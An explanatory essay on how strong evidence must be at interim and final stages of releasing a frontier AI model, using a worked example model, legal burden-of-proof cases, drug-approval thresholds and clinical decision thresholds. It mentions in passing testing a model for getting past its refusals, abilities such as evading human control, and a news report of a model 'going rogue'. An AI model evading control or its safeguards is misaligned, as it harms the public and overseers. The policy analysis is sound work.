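# Standards of evidence for staged decisions on releasing advanced AI models

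## What is a staged release decision, and what does a standard of evidence do in it?

In a staged release process, a decision-maker examines a new AI model at least twice to decide whether the public may use it. At the *interim check*, the decision-maker decides whether the model may move to a next step, such as further testing or access for a small group of users. At the *final determination*, the decision-maker permits general release, permits it with conditions, or refuses it. Both decisions rest on incomplete evidence, because nobody can observe in advance what millions of people will do with a model. The *evidentiary bar* is how strong that evidence must be before the decision-maker may make a given decision.

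Such processes are meant for "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines these as models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. The definition uses "could" because many of the precautions the paper proposes apply before anyone knows whether a particular model has such abilities.

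### One model, from training to release

Suppose a company has just finished training a model called Heron. Its engineers may already have tested a partly trained version, as Anderljung and colleagues suggest. Now a team tests the finished model. They have it attack a sealed-off computer network, try prompts meant to get past its refusals, and write up the results. For now, Heron runs only on the company's own machines, and only the test team can use it.

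The interim check comes four weeks later. A "go" decision permits limited access. For example, 500 vetted users might reach Heron over the internet for eight weeks, while the company logs their activity and can cut them off. The decision does not permit a public launch or publication of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which anyone with a copy can run without the company). After a "no-go" decision, the 500 users get no access, but the research can continue, and the company can add safeguards, retrain Heron and apply again. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists much the same options for a regulator whose tests fail to demonstrate acceptable safety: more tests, more safeguards, or further training on different data.

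A check could also come earlier, before internal use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how they decide to do so. If Heron's developer lets its own staff use the model for ordinary work before the interim check, it has already made a kind of release decision, perhaps without any stated bar.

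Limited access produces evidence that a test team cannot produce alone, because users connect the model to tools and use it for tasks that nobody planned for. If logs from this stage show that a user has extracted working attack code, a government with the power to do so might issue a *provisional order*, a temporary restriction that comes before a full finding. Access would then stop while investigators looked further.

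The final determination comes at the end of the eight weeks. "Go" permits general release. A conditional "go" might permit access only through the company's servers, with identity checks on customers. "No-go" stops the launch, and the decision-maker must then say separately whether the 500 users keep their access, since refusing general release does not by itself end it. A "go" commits the company to more if it publishes the model's weights, because it can withdraw a model that it hosts but cannot recall published copies.

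The company may argue for release with a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Because the use and setting are part of the claim, a safety case for 500 monitored users differs from one for the general public.

The company itself can make the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Under that policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the decision and informed the board before going ahead. In other schemes, a regulator authorises the release. The questions about evidence are the same either way, although a company that judges its own evidence has a stake in the answer.

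### Two ways to be wrong

A *wrongful release* is the release of a model that is in fact too dangerous. A *wrongful hold* is a decision not to release a model that is in fact acceptably safe, which denies it to people who would have used it for medicine, research or ordinary work.

These errors need not do equal harm. Suppose that releasing a safe model gains 1 unit of benefit, releasing a dangerous one loses 99, and holding a model gains and loses nothing. A wrongful hold then forgoes 1 unit, and a wrongful release loses 99. With the same evidence, a higher bar for release means fewer wrongful releases but more wrongful holds. Only better evidence reduces both. The 99-to-1 ratio is an assumption from which the bar can be calculated, but even before that calculation, it shows why "more likely safe than not" would be a strange rule for Heron.

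### Risk, confidence, burden and default

A release rule has four parts, and it can be strict in one and lax in another. People who argue about whether a rule is "strict" often have different parts in mind.

The acceptable level of risk is how much harm, and how often, society will tolerate. Mature industries put numbers on it. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use a *capability threshold* instead, a level of dangerous ability at which a policy or law requires stronger safeguards or a stop. The threshold is a proxy for risk, since a model's score on a virology test, for example, doesn't measure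 how many people would want to misuse the model or what other obstacles they would face.

Confidence is how sure the evidence must make the decision-maker that the risk is below the acceptable level. Two models can have the same estimated risk, but the estimate warrants more confidence for a model tested for six months than for one tested over a weekend. A decision-maker can require more confidence by setting a safety margin, a minimum distance between the measured result and the threshold. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for such a margin to cover weak testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' frameworks often leave it out.

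Ordinary wording tends not to separate level from confidence. The test in the old Anthropic policy was whether the company had "sufficiently established that we are unlikely to reach the Capability Threshold". This combines a probability ("unlikely") with a standard of proof ("sufficiently established"), and the quoted passage gives no figure for either, so two executives could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether Heron passes.

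The *burden of persuasion* determines which party loses if the evidence does not meet the standard. The *burden of production* is the duty to supply evidence on a point, and it can fall on a different party. For example, a regulator might have to persuade a judge that Heron is dangerous, while the company has to hand over every test result.

The burden of persuasion can decide a case when the evidence is close. *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a US Supreme Court case, began as a dispute over a disabled child's schooling. Brian Schaffer's parents thought the school district's plan for him was inadequate and wanted the district to pay for a private school. An administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents carried the burden, and ruled for the district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district. The same administrative judge reconsidered, found the evidence exactly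 balanced, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents because they were the ones asking for a change.

The *default* is whether a model is released or held if nobody proves anything or the deadline passes. It also applies until there is a ruling, and it can favour the side that bears the burden of proof. In special-education disputes, for example, the child stays in the current placement during the hearing, whichever side has the burden. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic has pitched lawmakers a draft bill under which the government could block a model only by convincing a federal judge of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would make release the default.

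A default can also change with time. Anderljung and colleagues propose that a model with no discovered severe risk, but notable uncertainty, should be released under restrictions and close monitoring. After perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, it could move to the class that needs no extra restrictions, even though a model can enter that class at release only if the assessment finds severe harm extremely unlikely. Whether that is reasonable depends on how likely the monitoring was to detect a problem.

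We can use Heron to test all four. Suppose a regulator's panel has this rule: the yearly chance that Heron contributes to a mass-casualty event must be below 1 in 10,000, the panel must be 95% confident of this, the developer has the burden of proof, and the default is to hold. After reading the evidence, the panel is 90% confident that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 and 97% confident that it is below 1 in 1,000. These figures are invented, and no panel today could estimate them so precisely. Each row of the table changes one part of the rule and keeps the evidence the same.

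| Part altered | New rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | As above | Hold: 90% falls short of 95% |
| Acceptable risk | Below 1 in 1,000 | Release: 97% clears 95% |
| Confidence | 85% | Release: 90% clears 85% |
| Burden of persuasion | Regulator must show, with 95% confidence, that the risk is not below 1 in 10,000 | Release: the panel is only 10% confident of that |
| Default | Release if the panel has not ruled by the deadline | Release if the panel is late; hold if it rules on time |

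In *Schaffer*, the burden of proof decided the case only because the evidence was evenly balanced, and the Supreme Court remarked that very few cases are. The burden rarely matters when the standard is a probability above 50%, but it matters much more often when the standard is 95%. If the developer must prove safety, Heron is held back at any confidence below 95%; if the regulator must prove danger, Heron is released at any confidence in its safety above 5%. Between 5% and 95%, the side without the burden wins, and confidence in the safety of a new and poorly understood model is likely to fall in that range.

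### What the legal standards offer

Courts have long had names for different degrees of confidence. *Reasonable suspicion*, the weakest of the familiar American standards, allows a police officer to stop someone briefly based on specific facts that fall well short of proof. *Preponderance of the evidence*, the ordinary standard in civil suits, means that a claim is more likely true than not. *Clear and convincing evidence* is a higher standard, and *beyond reasonable doubt*, the standard for criminal conviction, is higher still.

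Courts mostly do not attach numbers to these phrases. The exception is preponderance, which lawyers commonly read as a greater than 50% chance, as the law firm Clark Hill's *Supreme Court Clarifies Burden of Proof in FLSA Exemption Cases* (2025) does. Clear and convincing evidence is usually taken to mean "highly probable", the phrase that the National Law Review reports from the trial in a recent overtime dispute. The employer lost that trial because it had not shown to that standard that its sales staff were exempt from overtime pay. The Supreme Court reversed in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), holding that a preponderance was enough. The employer carried the burden of proof throughout, and the dispute before the justices was only about the level of confidence required.

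The fullest account of what a standard is for comes from *Addington v. Texas* (1979), about a man whose mother had asked a court to commit him indefinitely to a mental hospital. The Supreme Court explained that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the parties. In a suit over money, the two sides share that risk roughly equally. In a criminal trial, society takes on nearly all of it because a wrongful conviction is so grave. *In re Winship* (1970) had already described reasonable doubt as a prime means of reducing convictions that rest on factual error. For Addington, the Court chose the middle standard. It rejected a preponderance because a person should not share the risk equally when a mistake would hurt him much more than the state. It also rejected reasonable doubt, because psychiatrists' predictions of dangerousness are so uncertain that the state might never be able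 to meet that standard.

That last argument applies to Heron because a release decision is also a prediction about danger. If no available test could meet the standard, the evidence makes no difference and the burden of persuasion decides every case. The justices also acknowledged that they knew of no directly relevant studies of how jurors understand the three standards, and they doubted that people understand the middle one as well as the other two.

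It is less clear which side the legal tradition favours. A developer could cite it for the view that the government needs strong proof before it restrains anyone. A regulator could cite the same reasoning from *Addington* for the opposite rule, that the public should not bear an equal share of the risk if a wrongful release would hurt it far more than a wrongful hold would hurt the company. I think the regulator's reading follows the Court's logic more closely when the losses really are 99 to 1, but the standards do not establish that ratio. Nobody can apply a standard such as "clear and convincing evidence" until someone specifies whether the evidence must show safety or danger.

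### Two opposite meanings of a lower interim bar

The same omission makes "a lower bar at the interim check" ambiguous. It can mean a lower bar for "go", where weaker evidence of safety is enough to proceed and more models get through, or a lower bar for "stop", where weaker evidence of danger is enough to halt and fewer get through.

Suppose the evidence at the interim check leaves an 85% chance that Heron is acceptably safe. One regulator requires 95% confidence in safety for general release but only 80% for limited access, so it lets Heron go ahead. Another regulator can refuse general release only if danger is more likely than not, but can pause a model at the interim check on a 10% chance of danger. It pauses Heron, because the chance of danger is 15%. Both regulators can truthfully say that they accept weaker evidence at the interim check than at the end, even though they made opposite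 decisions.

Temporary court orders are an example of the lower bar for "stop". In October 2026 a federal judge in Texas halted construction of border barriers in the Big Bend region while a lawsuit against it continued. Common Dreams' *'Historic Victory': Judge Blocks Trump's Big Bend Border Construction—For Now* (2026) reports that she found the plaintiffs likely to succeed on at least one claim and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order. They did not yet have to win the case to get the order. A provisional order against an AI model would work similarly.

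A single process can set a lower bar both for granting limited access and for pausing it, but the two thresholds must be consistent. A regulator who admitted models at 80% confidence in safety and paused them at a 10% chance of danger would admit Heron and then have to pause it immediately. Since a model admitted at 80% confidence can have a 20% chance of danger, the pause threshold must be above 20%.

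## How strong must the evidence be before a model is released?

The 80% and 95% thresholds in the last example were arbitrary. A decision-maker can instead calculate a threshold from how bad each of the two errors would be.

### Deriving the ceiling

Let p be the probability that Heron is dangerous, given all the evidence so far. Let B be the benefit that people lose if the decision-maker holds a safe model, and let H be the net loss from releasing a dangerous one: the harm it does, minus any good it also does. Holding counts as zero. The expected value of release is then

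(1 − p) × B − p × H

and release is better than holding when this is above zero, which happens when

p < B / (B + H).

The right-hand side is the maximum acceptable probability of danger. With B = 1 and H = 99, it is 1%. With H = 9,999, it falls to 0.01%. When Heron had a 15% chance of being dangerous, general release would have had an expected value of 0.85 − 14.85 = −14 units, using B = 1 and H = 99.

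If someone states how confident they must be that a model is safe before releasing it, the formula also shows how much worse they think it is to release an unsafe model than to withhold a safe one.

| Required confidence in safety | Ceiling on p | Implied ratio of H to B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 20% | 4 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 9,999 |

A bar of 95% sounds demanding, but it is too low by a factor of five if the losses really are 99 to 1.

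B and H have to include everyone's gains and losses. Suppose a company would collect the whole benefit of a safe release but bear only 9 of the 99 units of harm from a dangerous one. Even if it applied the formula honestly, it would get a ceiling of 10% instead of 1% by counting only its own gains and losses.

### What lowers the ceiling and what raises it

If a release can't be reversed, H is larger and the ceiling is lower. Suppose the company hosts Heron and would notice trouble early enough to limit the loss to 9 units. The ceiling is then 10%. If it publishes the weights, it can't stop the harm, so the loss is the full 99 units and the ceiling is 1%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in its risk model with a multiplier for the form of release. The multiplier is 1 for public access through the company's servers and lower for restricted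 access. It can be higher than 1 for open weights, because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

The option to wait also lowers the ceiling. In the formula a hold is final, but in practice a company can usually test further and apply again. Suppose two more months of testing would show for certain whether Heron is dangerous, and the delay would lose a tenth of the benefit of a safe model. Waiting is then worth (1 − p) × 0.9, since a dangerous model would never be released. Immediate release is better only if p is below 0.1 / (0.1 + 99), or about 0.1%. At p = 0.5%, Heron is under the original ceiling, but releasing it now is worth 0.5 units, while waiting is worth about 0.9.

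Real tests are less conclusive, so the ceiling should fall by less. If no feasible test could change the decision, waiting has no value and the ceiling stays at 1%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) similarly argues that pausing AI development reduces danger only if safety research turns the extra time into protection. Nobody has measured how productive that research is, and models already in use continue to pose a risk during a pause.

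Defensive uses raise the ceiling. If Heron can find flaws in hospital software before criminals do, withholding it leaves hospitals exposed, and that loss belongs in B. Increasing B from 1 to 3 while H stays at 99 raises the ceiling to 2.9%. Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* reflects concern for this kind of benefit. It favours measures that target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and a risk strategy that speeds up defensive uses of AI.

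However, B includes only what people lose if this particular model is not generally released. If hospitals' security teams can use Heron under limited access, much of the defensive benefit does not depend on a public launch. People also keep the models they already have. A columnist in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that existing AI could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today. If so, B is smaller than the total value of AI would suggest, though older models may be no substitute when the new model's advantage is in defence.

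### Why 50% is not a natural standard

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that there is surprisingly little justification for the "more likely than not" standard used in civil courts, which requires a probability above 50%. Courts and textbooks usually justify it by asserting that mistakes in either direction are equally bad in a civil case. Kaplow suspects that 50% owes much of its appeal to being the only obvious number between 0% and 100%. He compares the standard to a doctor recommending surgery whenever the chance that a patient has the disease exceeds 50%. The doctor should also consider how much surgery would help a sick patient and harm a healthy one.

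Kaplow applies the same reasoning to licensing, where a tribunal decides whether to permit future conduct. If the tribunal becomes slightly stricter, it will refuse more harmful applicants, and society gains the harm avoided minus the benefit those applicants would have enjoyed. It will also refuse more harmless applicants, whose benefit is lost. The tribunal should keep tightening until the gain and the loss are equal. At that point, the probability that an applicant at the threshold is harmful equals B divided by H, which is the ceiling derived above in another form.

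A 50% rule leaves out harm and benefit. It minimises the number of mistakes, which is the right aim only if all mistakes are equally bad. Otherwise, Kaplow writes, the right threshold "could be anything". A tribunal should refuse a licence only if it is nearly certain of harm when the activity does little harm compared with its benefit, but a small probability of harm is enough to refuse when the harm could be great. An examiner should therefore be surer that a driver is safe if the driver will carry hazardous substances.

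The ceiling depends on the ratio of B to H, so it stays the same if both are a thousand times larger. A developer who says that AI could cure diseases and a critic who says that it could cause a pandemic are both describing large stakes, but setting the standard requires comparing the size of the benefit with the size of the harm.

The decision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of models reaching a final determination that are dangerous. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 such models are dangerous, and that safe models produce test results like Heron's ten times as often as dangerous ones do. Heron's chance of being dangerous is then about 0.5%, and it passes under a 1% ceiling. If 100 of every 1,000 are dangerous, the same results imply a chance of about 1.1%, and Heron fails. Kaplow warns that ignoring base rates when licensing future conduct would be harmful, just as it would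 be in reading a medical test, though some lawyers are uneasy about using them.

The formula is limited because it takes the models that come up for decision as given. Kaplow notes that approval standards also affect what people do before they apply, and drug research is one of his examples. A developer who expects a 1% ceiling might spend more on safety, or might abandon a project that would have turned out well, and the formula includes neither effect.

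### The drug-approval study

Researchers have used data to make this kind of calculation for drug approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By convention, drug trials are designed to give a drug that does not work a 2.5% chance of approval. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates what that chance should be for 25 of the most lethal diseases in the United States.

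An earlier working paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), sets out the method. Half the patients in a trial receive the drug and half receive a placebo or an existing treatment. Before the trial, the drug is equally likely to work or to do nothing except cause side effects. Approving a useless drug harms each future patient by 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), a figure based on US data about harm from medical treatment. The harm to each patient from rejecting a working drug equals the severity of the disease, which depends on how many people it kills and how badly it disables the others.

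The trial itself also causes harm, because participants who take a useless drug suffer its side effects and each additional participant delays a working drug for everyone. The method then finds the combination of trial size and approval cut-off that minimises the expected harm. The table gives results from the working paper.

| Disease | Severity | Best rate of approving useless drugs | Patients in each half of the trial |
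|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The published article gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The conventional 2.5% threshold is therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer. For someone with pancreatic cancer and no good treatment, trying a useless drug does far less harm than missing one that works.

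The 27.9% error rate is the chance of approving a drug if it is useless, whereas p is the chance that a drug is useless, given its trial result. If we use the severity of pancreatic cancer for B and the harm from side effects for H, the ceiling on p is 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.07), or 91%. A drug whose result falls exactly on the cut-off is about 91% likely to be useless, but on these assumptions it is still just worth approving. For prostate cancer, the ceiling is about 42%.

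The study's figures assume even starting odds and equal harm from side effects for every disease, and they don't transfer to AI. A dying patient can accept the risk of a doubtful drug for themselves, but most people whom a dangerous model could harm never agreed to its release. But the principle of setting the tolerated error rate by the harm a wrong decision would cause does transfer. A regulator that used the same error rate for a coding assistant and a model that could help design a pathogen would repeat the mistake that the study attributes to the 2.5% convention.

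### Ceilings proposed for advanced AI

Explicit limits on the probability of an AI catastrophe are rare. The clearest example is in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The paper suggests that a government could require each company to incur "less than 1% existential risk per month", as judged by independent assessors, though the 1% is illustrative. The group argues that a regulator would do better to cap risk directly, because pauses and limits on how companies use computing power are imperfect proxies for it. The group calls this its best guess at the ideal regime, but concedes that it would need more preparation and might be difficult to run competently.

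Gan calculates that a hazard at the monthly limit of 1% adds up to a chance of about 11% over a year. If four companies each ran at the limit and their risks were independent, the yearly chance would be about 38%. Even the 11% is more than a thousand times the 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death that the UK nuclear industry treats as unacceptable.

Under the formula, 1% is the break-even point only if the harm from a catastrophe is 99 times the benefit of one more month of development, or a little over eight years of such benefits. Few people would consider the harm from human extinction that small. The 1% figure makes more sense as an improvement on a worse alternative. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) cites the group's worked example, in which the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development goes at full speed and about 40% under a government cap on risk. Both figures are judgements, and the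 reduction can be well worth having without making a 40% risk acceptable.

A limit on risk can also conflict with a limit on delay. In Gan's scenario, based on the same group's judgements, the most advanced model would be about 57 times too hazardous without new safety research. Fixing that would take at least 17 months, even with all computing power devoted to safety. The lead company's programme would take 18 months at full speed, and a rival might catch up after about a year's delay, so the company has at most 30 months. It can stay within both limits only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

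Laws and companies have mostly put numbers only on the severity of harm, although *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines a risk threshold by both severity and likelihood. As Anterola and colleagues note, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's draft federal bill uses similar figures, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. xAI's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, refers to a "non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but doesn't put a number on "non-trivial".

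Proposals for international treaties mostly set limits on the computation used in training. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found limits ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Such a limit can identify models that need examination, but it does not measure how likely a particular model is to be dangerous. The first limit in OpenAI's November 2026 proposal would instead depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

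### Can anyone estimate p or H?

The main objection to this approach is that nobody knows the inputs. Nuclear engineers can draw on decades of reactor operation, but a new AI model has no such record. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes involve debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range when a regulator wants a single cutoff. Testing does not remove the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted by Scholefield and colleagues, has said that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

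Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks a year, the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success. They find the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any numerical threshold. They do produce figures for cyberattacks, but describe their inputs as illustrative assumptions. Even the harm that cybercrime does without AI is uncertain. One estimate they use is about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion.

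Another method is to ask experts. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* describes an MIT survey in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 categories of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030. The survey counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, so one answer could cover very different values of H. It also asked about categories of risk in the world at large, so its results are of little use for estimating how much risk releasing one particular model would add.

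Refusing to estimate does not avoid the trade-off. Any rule that releases some models and holds others sets a limit, and that limit implies a view about how bad it is to release a dangerous model compared with holding back a safe one. Montazerhodjat and Lo demonstrate this by running their calculation in reverse. A conventional trial with a 2.5% error rate and a 90% chance of detecting a working drug would be the best design for a disease with a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients. None of the 25 diseases in their study is that mild. Patients bear the consequences of the convention even though whoever chose it did not have to think about severity.

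This reply is strong against anyone who rejects the formula but proposes "more likely than not" or "95% confident" as a neutral alternative. It is weaker against a rule such as "release the model if it passes these six tests". To work out the ratio implied by that rule, we need to know how likely a model that barely passes is to be dangerous. If that probability is 10%, the rule implies that a wrongful release is 9 times worse than a wrongful hold; if it is 0.1%, 999 times worse. The drug researchers could work backwards to a ratio because they had assumed even starting odds and a known pattern of trial results. For AI, the implied ratio is as uncertain as p.

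Even so, a rough range can be enough to decide. If the panel believes that p is between 2% and 20%, and that H is at least 99 times B, it should hold Heron wherever p falls in that range. If p might be either 0.1% or 5%, and the panel gives each equal weight, the average is 2.55%, which is above the 1% ceiling, so the panel should still hold. Similarly, if H might be either 99 or 9,999 times B, with equal weight on each, the average is 5,049 times B, and the ceiling falls to about 0.02%. In both cases the worse possibility accounts for most of the average, so uncertainty about the inputs is a poor reason for a lenient standard.

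A critic could abuse the same arithmetic to block any model by imagining a terrible enough outcome and giving it a small probability. The best protection is to make people show how they reached their numbers. If a critic says that Heron could cause a billion units of harm, the panel can ask who would cause it, how many attempts they would make, how much Heron would improve their chance of success, and what would stop them. The answers may still be guesses, but other experts can check and dispute each one.

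## Can the interim check accept weaker evidence than the final determination?

The 1% ceiling applies to a choice between releasing Heron and holding it. The interim check adds the option of keeping Heron from the public while learning more about it. That can be the best choice even when general release would be a serious mistake, so an interim check can sometimes accept much weaker evidence of safety than a final determination. How much weaker depends on the resources the next stage requires, how much harm it allows and how likely it is to change the decision.

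### When is it worth going on?

Kaplow (2013), in *Multistage Adjudication*, asks how strict each decision should be when a legal case passes through several. An American civil suit can end on a motion to dismiss, before the two sides exchange evidence, at summary judgment, after the exchange but before a trial, or with a verdict. The Supreme Court lets a complaint survive a motion to dismiss if it is "plausible". Kaplow points out that this test may be nearly empty, because a case should go on if it is plausible, and it is plausible if letting it go on is reasonable. A rule that Heron may proceed if its interim results are "satisfactory" would have the same defect.

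Most of the article concerns penalties for past conduct. The prospect of a lawsuit discourages harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless acts that a court might mistake for harmful ones, which Kaplow calls chilling. Each decision to continue a case changes both effects and adds legal costs, so the right rule is complicated. His rule for licensing, drug approval and other decisions about future conduct, which he covers in a short section, is much simpler. The tribunal should continue when the expected gain from better decisions exceeds the expected loss from new mistakes plus the cost of continuing. A doctor deciding whether to order another test faces nearly the same problem.

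If the evidence so far favours permission, continuing produces a gain when it leads to blocking harmful activities and a loss when it leads to blocking harmless ones. If the evidence favours refusal, the gain comes from permitting harmless activities and the loss from permitting harmful ones.

Kaplow's *Optimal Multistage Adjudication* (2017) presents the argument mathematically and again treats licensing as the simpler problem. A licensing decision has to include base rates, but they are irrelevant to the part of his court model that deals with deterrence.

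The reasoning about information, cost and the links between stages carries over from courts to licensing. The reasoning about deterrence carries over only insofar as approval standards affect which models companies build. The calculation below leaves out that effect, as does the release formula.

### Calculating the interim ceiling

Suppose that, given the evidence at the interim check, Heron is dangerous with probability p. If Heron proceeds, the company spends eight weeks gathering further evidence, and the decision-maker then uses it to pass or fail Heron. This final test fails 95% of dangerous models and passes 90% of safe ones. The staff, computing and delay it requires amount to a loss of 0.05 units, a twentieth of the benefit of releasing a safe model. Heron gets general release if it passes and no release if it fails. For now, assume that limited access does no harm of its own.

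A safe model passes with probability 0.9 and brings 1 unit of benefit. A dangerous model passes with probability 0.05 and loses 99 units. Continuing is therefore worth

(1 − p) × 0.9 − p × 0.05 × 99 − 0.05 = 0.85 − 5.85p.

Stopping is worth zero, so continuing is better when p is below 0.85 / 5.85, or about 14.5%, even though the ceiling for release is still 1%.

To see how both ceilings can be right, imagine 1,000 models that each have a 10% chance of being dangerous when they reach the interim check.

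| | Pass the final test | Fail the final test |
|---|---|---|
| 900 safe models | 810 | 90 |
| 100 dangerous models | 5 | 95 |

Of the 815 models that pass, 5 are dangerous, or about 0.6%. A model with a 10% chance of being dangerous before the test therefore falls below the 1% ceiling if it passes. Just over half of the models that fail are dangerous. Releasing the 815 gains 810 units and loses 495, and testing all 1,000 uses another 50, for a net gain of 265. Releasing all 1,000 without the test would lose 9,000.

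In an earlier example, Heron's chance of being dangerous was 15% at the interim check, just above the interim ceiling. If Heron passed the final test, that chance would fall to about 0.97%, below the 1% ceiling for release. But the expected gain from running the test is only about 0.02 units, less than its cost of 0.05. If Heron's chance of being dangerous were above 15.4% at the interim check, even a pass would leave it over the 1% ceiling, so the test could not change the decision.

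There is also a lower limit on p, below which the final test is not worth running. Releasing Heron without the test is worth 1 − 100p, and testing first is worth 0.85 − 5.85p, so immediate release is better when p is below about 0.16%. At p = 0.1%, for example, immediate release is worth 0.90 and testing first is worth 0.84. At such low probabilities, the expense of the test and the chance of wrongly holding a safe model outweigh the benefit of catching the rare dangerous one.

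Doctors have used this structure for decades. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability is below the lower threshold, test and act on the result if it is between the two, and treat without testing if it is above the higher one. If holding a model corresponds to treating a patient, Heron's two thresholds are 0.16% and 14.5%.

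*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that both can be calculated from the threshold for treating without a test and the test's accuracy. A safe model is 18 times as likely to pass Heron's final test as a dangerous one (90% against 5%). If running the test had no drawbacks, the interim check could therefore accept odds of danger 18 times as high as the release decision could. The limit for release is 1 to 99, or 1%, so the interim limit would be 18 to 99, or 15.4%. The test's drawbacks reduce this to 14.5%. If safe and dangerous models were equally likely to pass the test, the interim check could accept no more than a 1% chance of danger, however long the test took.

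These thresholds assume that the pass mark is fixed. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that this assumption leads doctors to test too little, because many tests give a score and the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. The same could be true of Heron. Suppose a stricter pass mark fails 99% of dangerous models but passes only 70% of safe ones. Continuing is then worth 0.65 − 1.69p, and the interim ceiling rises to about 38%. The stricter mark is better than the original whenever p is above about 5%. A decision-maker who will apply a stricter final pass mark to doubtful models can therefore accept weaker evidence of safety at the interim check.

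### What a lower interim bar depends on

The interim ceiling of 14.5% is much less robust than the final ceiling of 1%, which depends only on B and H. Each row of the table changes only one assumption.

| Assumption changed | Value of continuing | Interim ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 − 5.85p | 14.5% |
| Limited access adds 5% of the full harm | 0.85 − 10.8p | 7.9% |
| The final test catches only half of dangerous models | 0.85 − 50.4p | 1.7% |
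| The decision-maker releases half of the models that fail | 0.90 − 52.9p | 1.7% |
| A compulsory final test costs 0.88 | 0.02 − 5.85p | 0.34% |
| The company publishes the weights at the interim stage | 1 − 100p | 1% |

The interim standard can therefore be lower than the final one only under four conditions: the next stage must expose few people to harm, the decision-maker must be able to reverse that stage, the final test must separate safe models from dangerous ones, and the decision-maker must be willing to refuse release afterwards. The cost of the test also matters, but it must be very high before the interim standard becomes stricter than the final one.

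A dangerous model can do harm during limited access if, for example, one of the 500 users extracts attack code before the company notices. At 5% of the full harm, this damage would be 4.95 units, whether or not the model later failed the final test. If limited access brought 20% of the full harm, the interim ceiling would fall to about 3.3%.

Limited access can also do some good. If limited access to a safe model brought 5% of the full benefit, just as limited access to a dangerous one brought 5% of the full harm, the ceiling would rise only from 7.9% to 8.3%, because the potential harm is so much larger than the benefit. A business that counts only its own returns could reach a more permissive answer. In a model of companies adopting AI, *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) finds that a pilot can be better than either full deployment or waiting because the company can still decide not to deploy.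 The pilot is worthwhile only if the capability it creates is valuable enough relative to the pilot's cost and what the company gives up by not deploying fully.

The choice of users can matter as much as their number. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a game between a defender and an attacker to study releases that include Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A public release gives both sides the newest model, but a release to the defender alone leaves the attacker one generation behind. For Mythos Preview, the defender-only release did better throughout the range of costs the paper examined, and the best head start lasted 12 or 24 rounds of the game, depending on the version. Limiting Heron to hospital security teams would create the same kind of head start, which would disappear if attackers got in through one of the teams' accounts.

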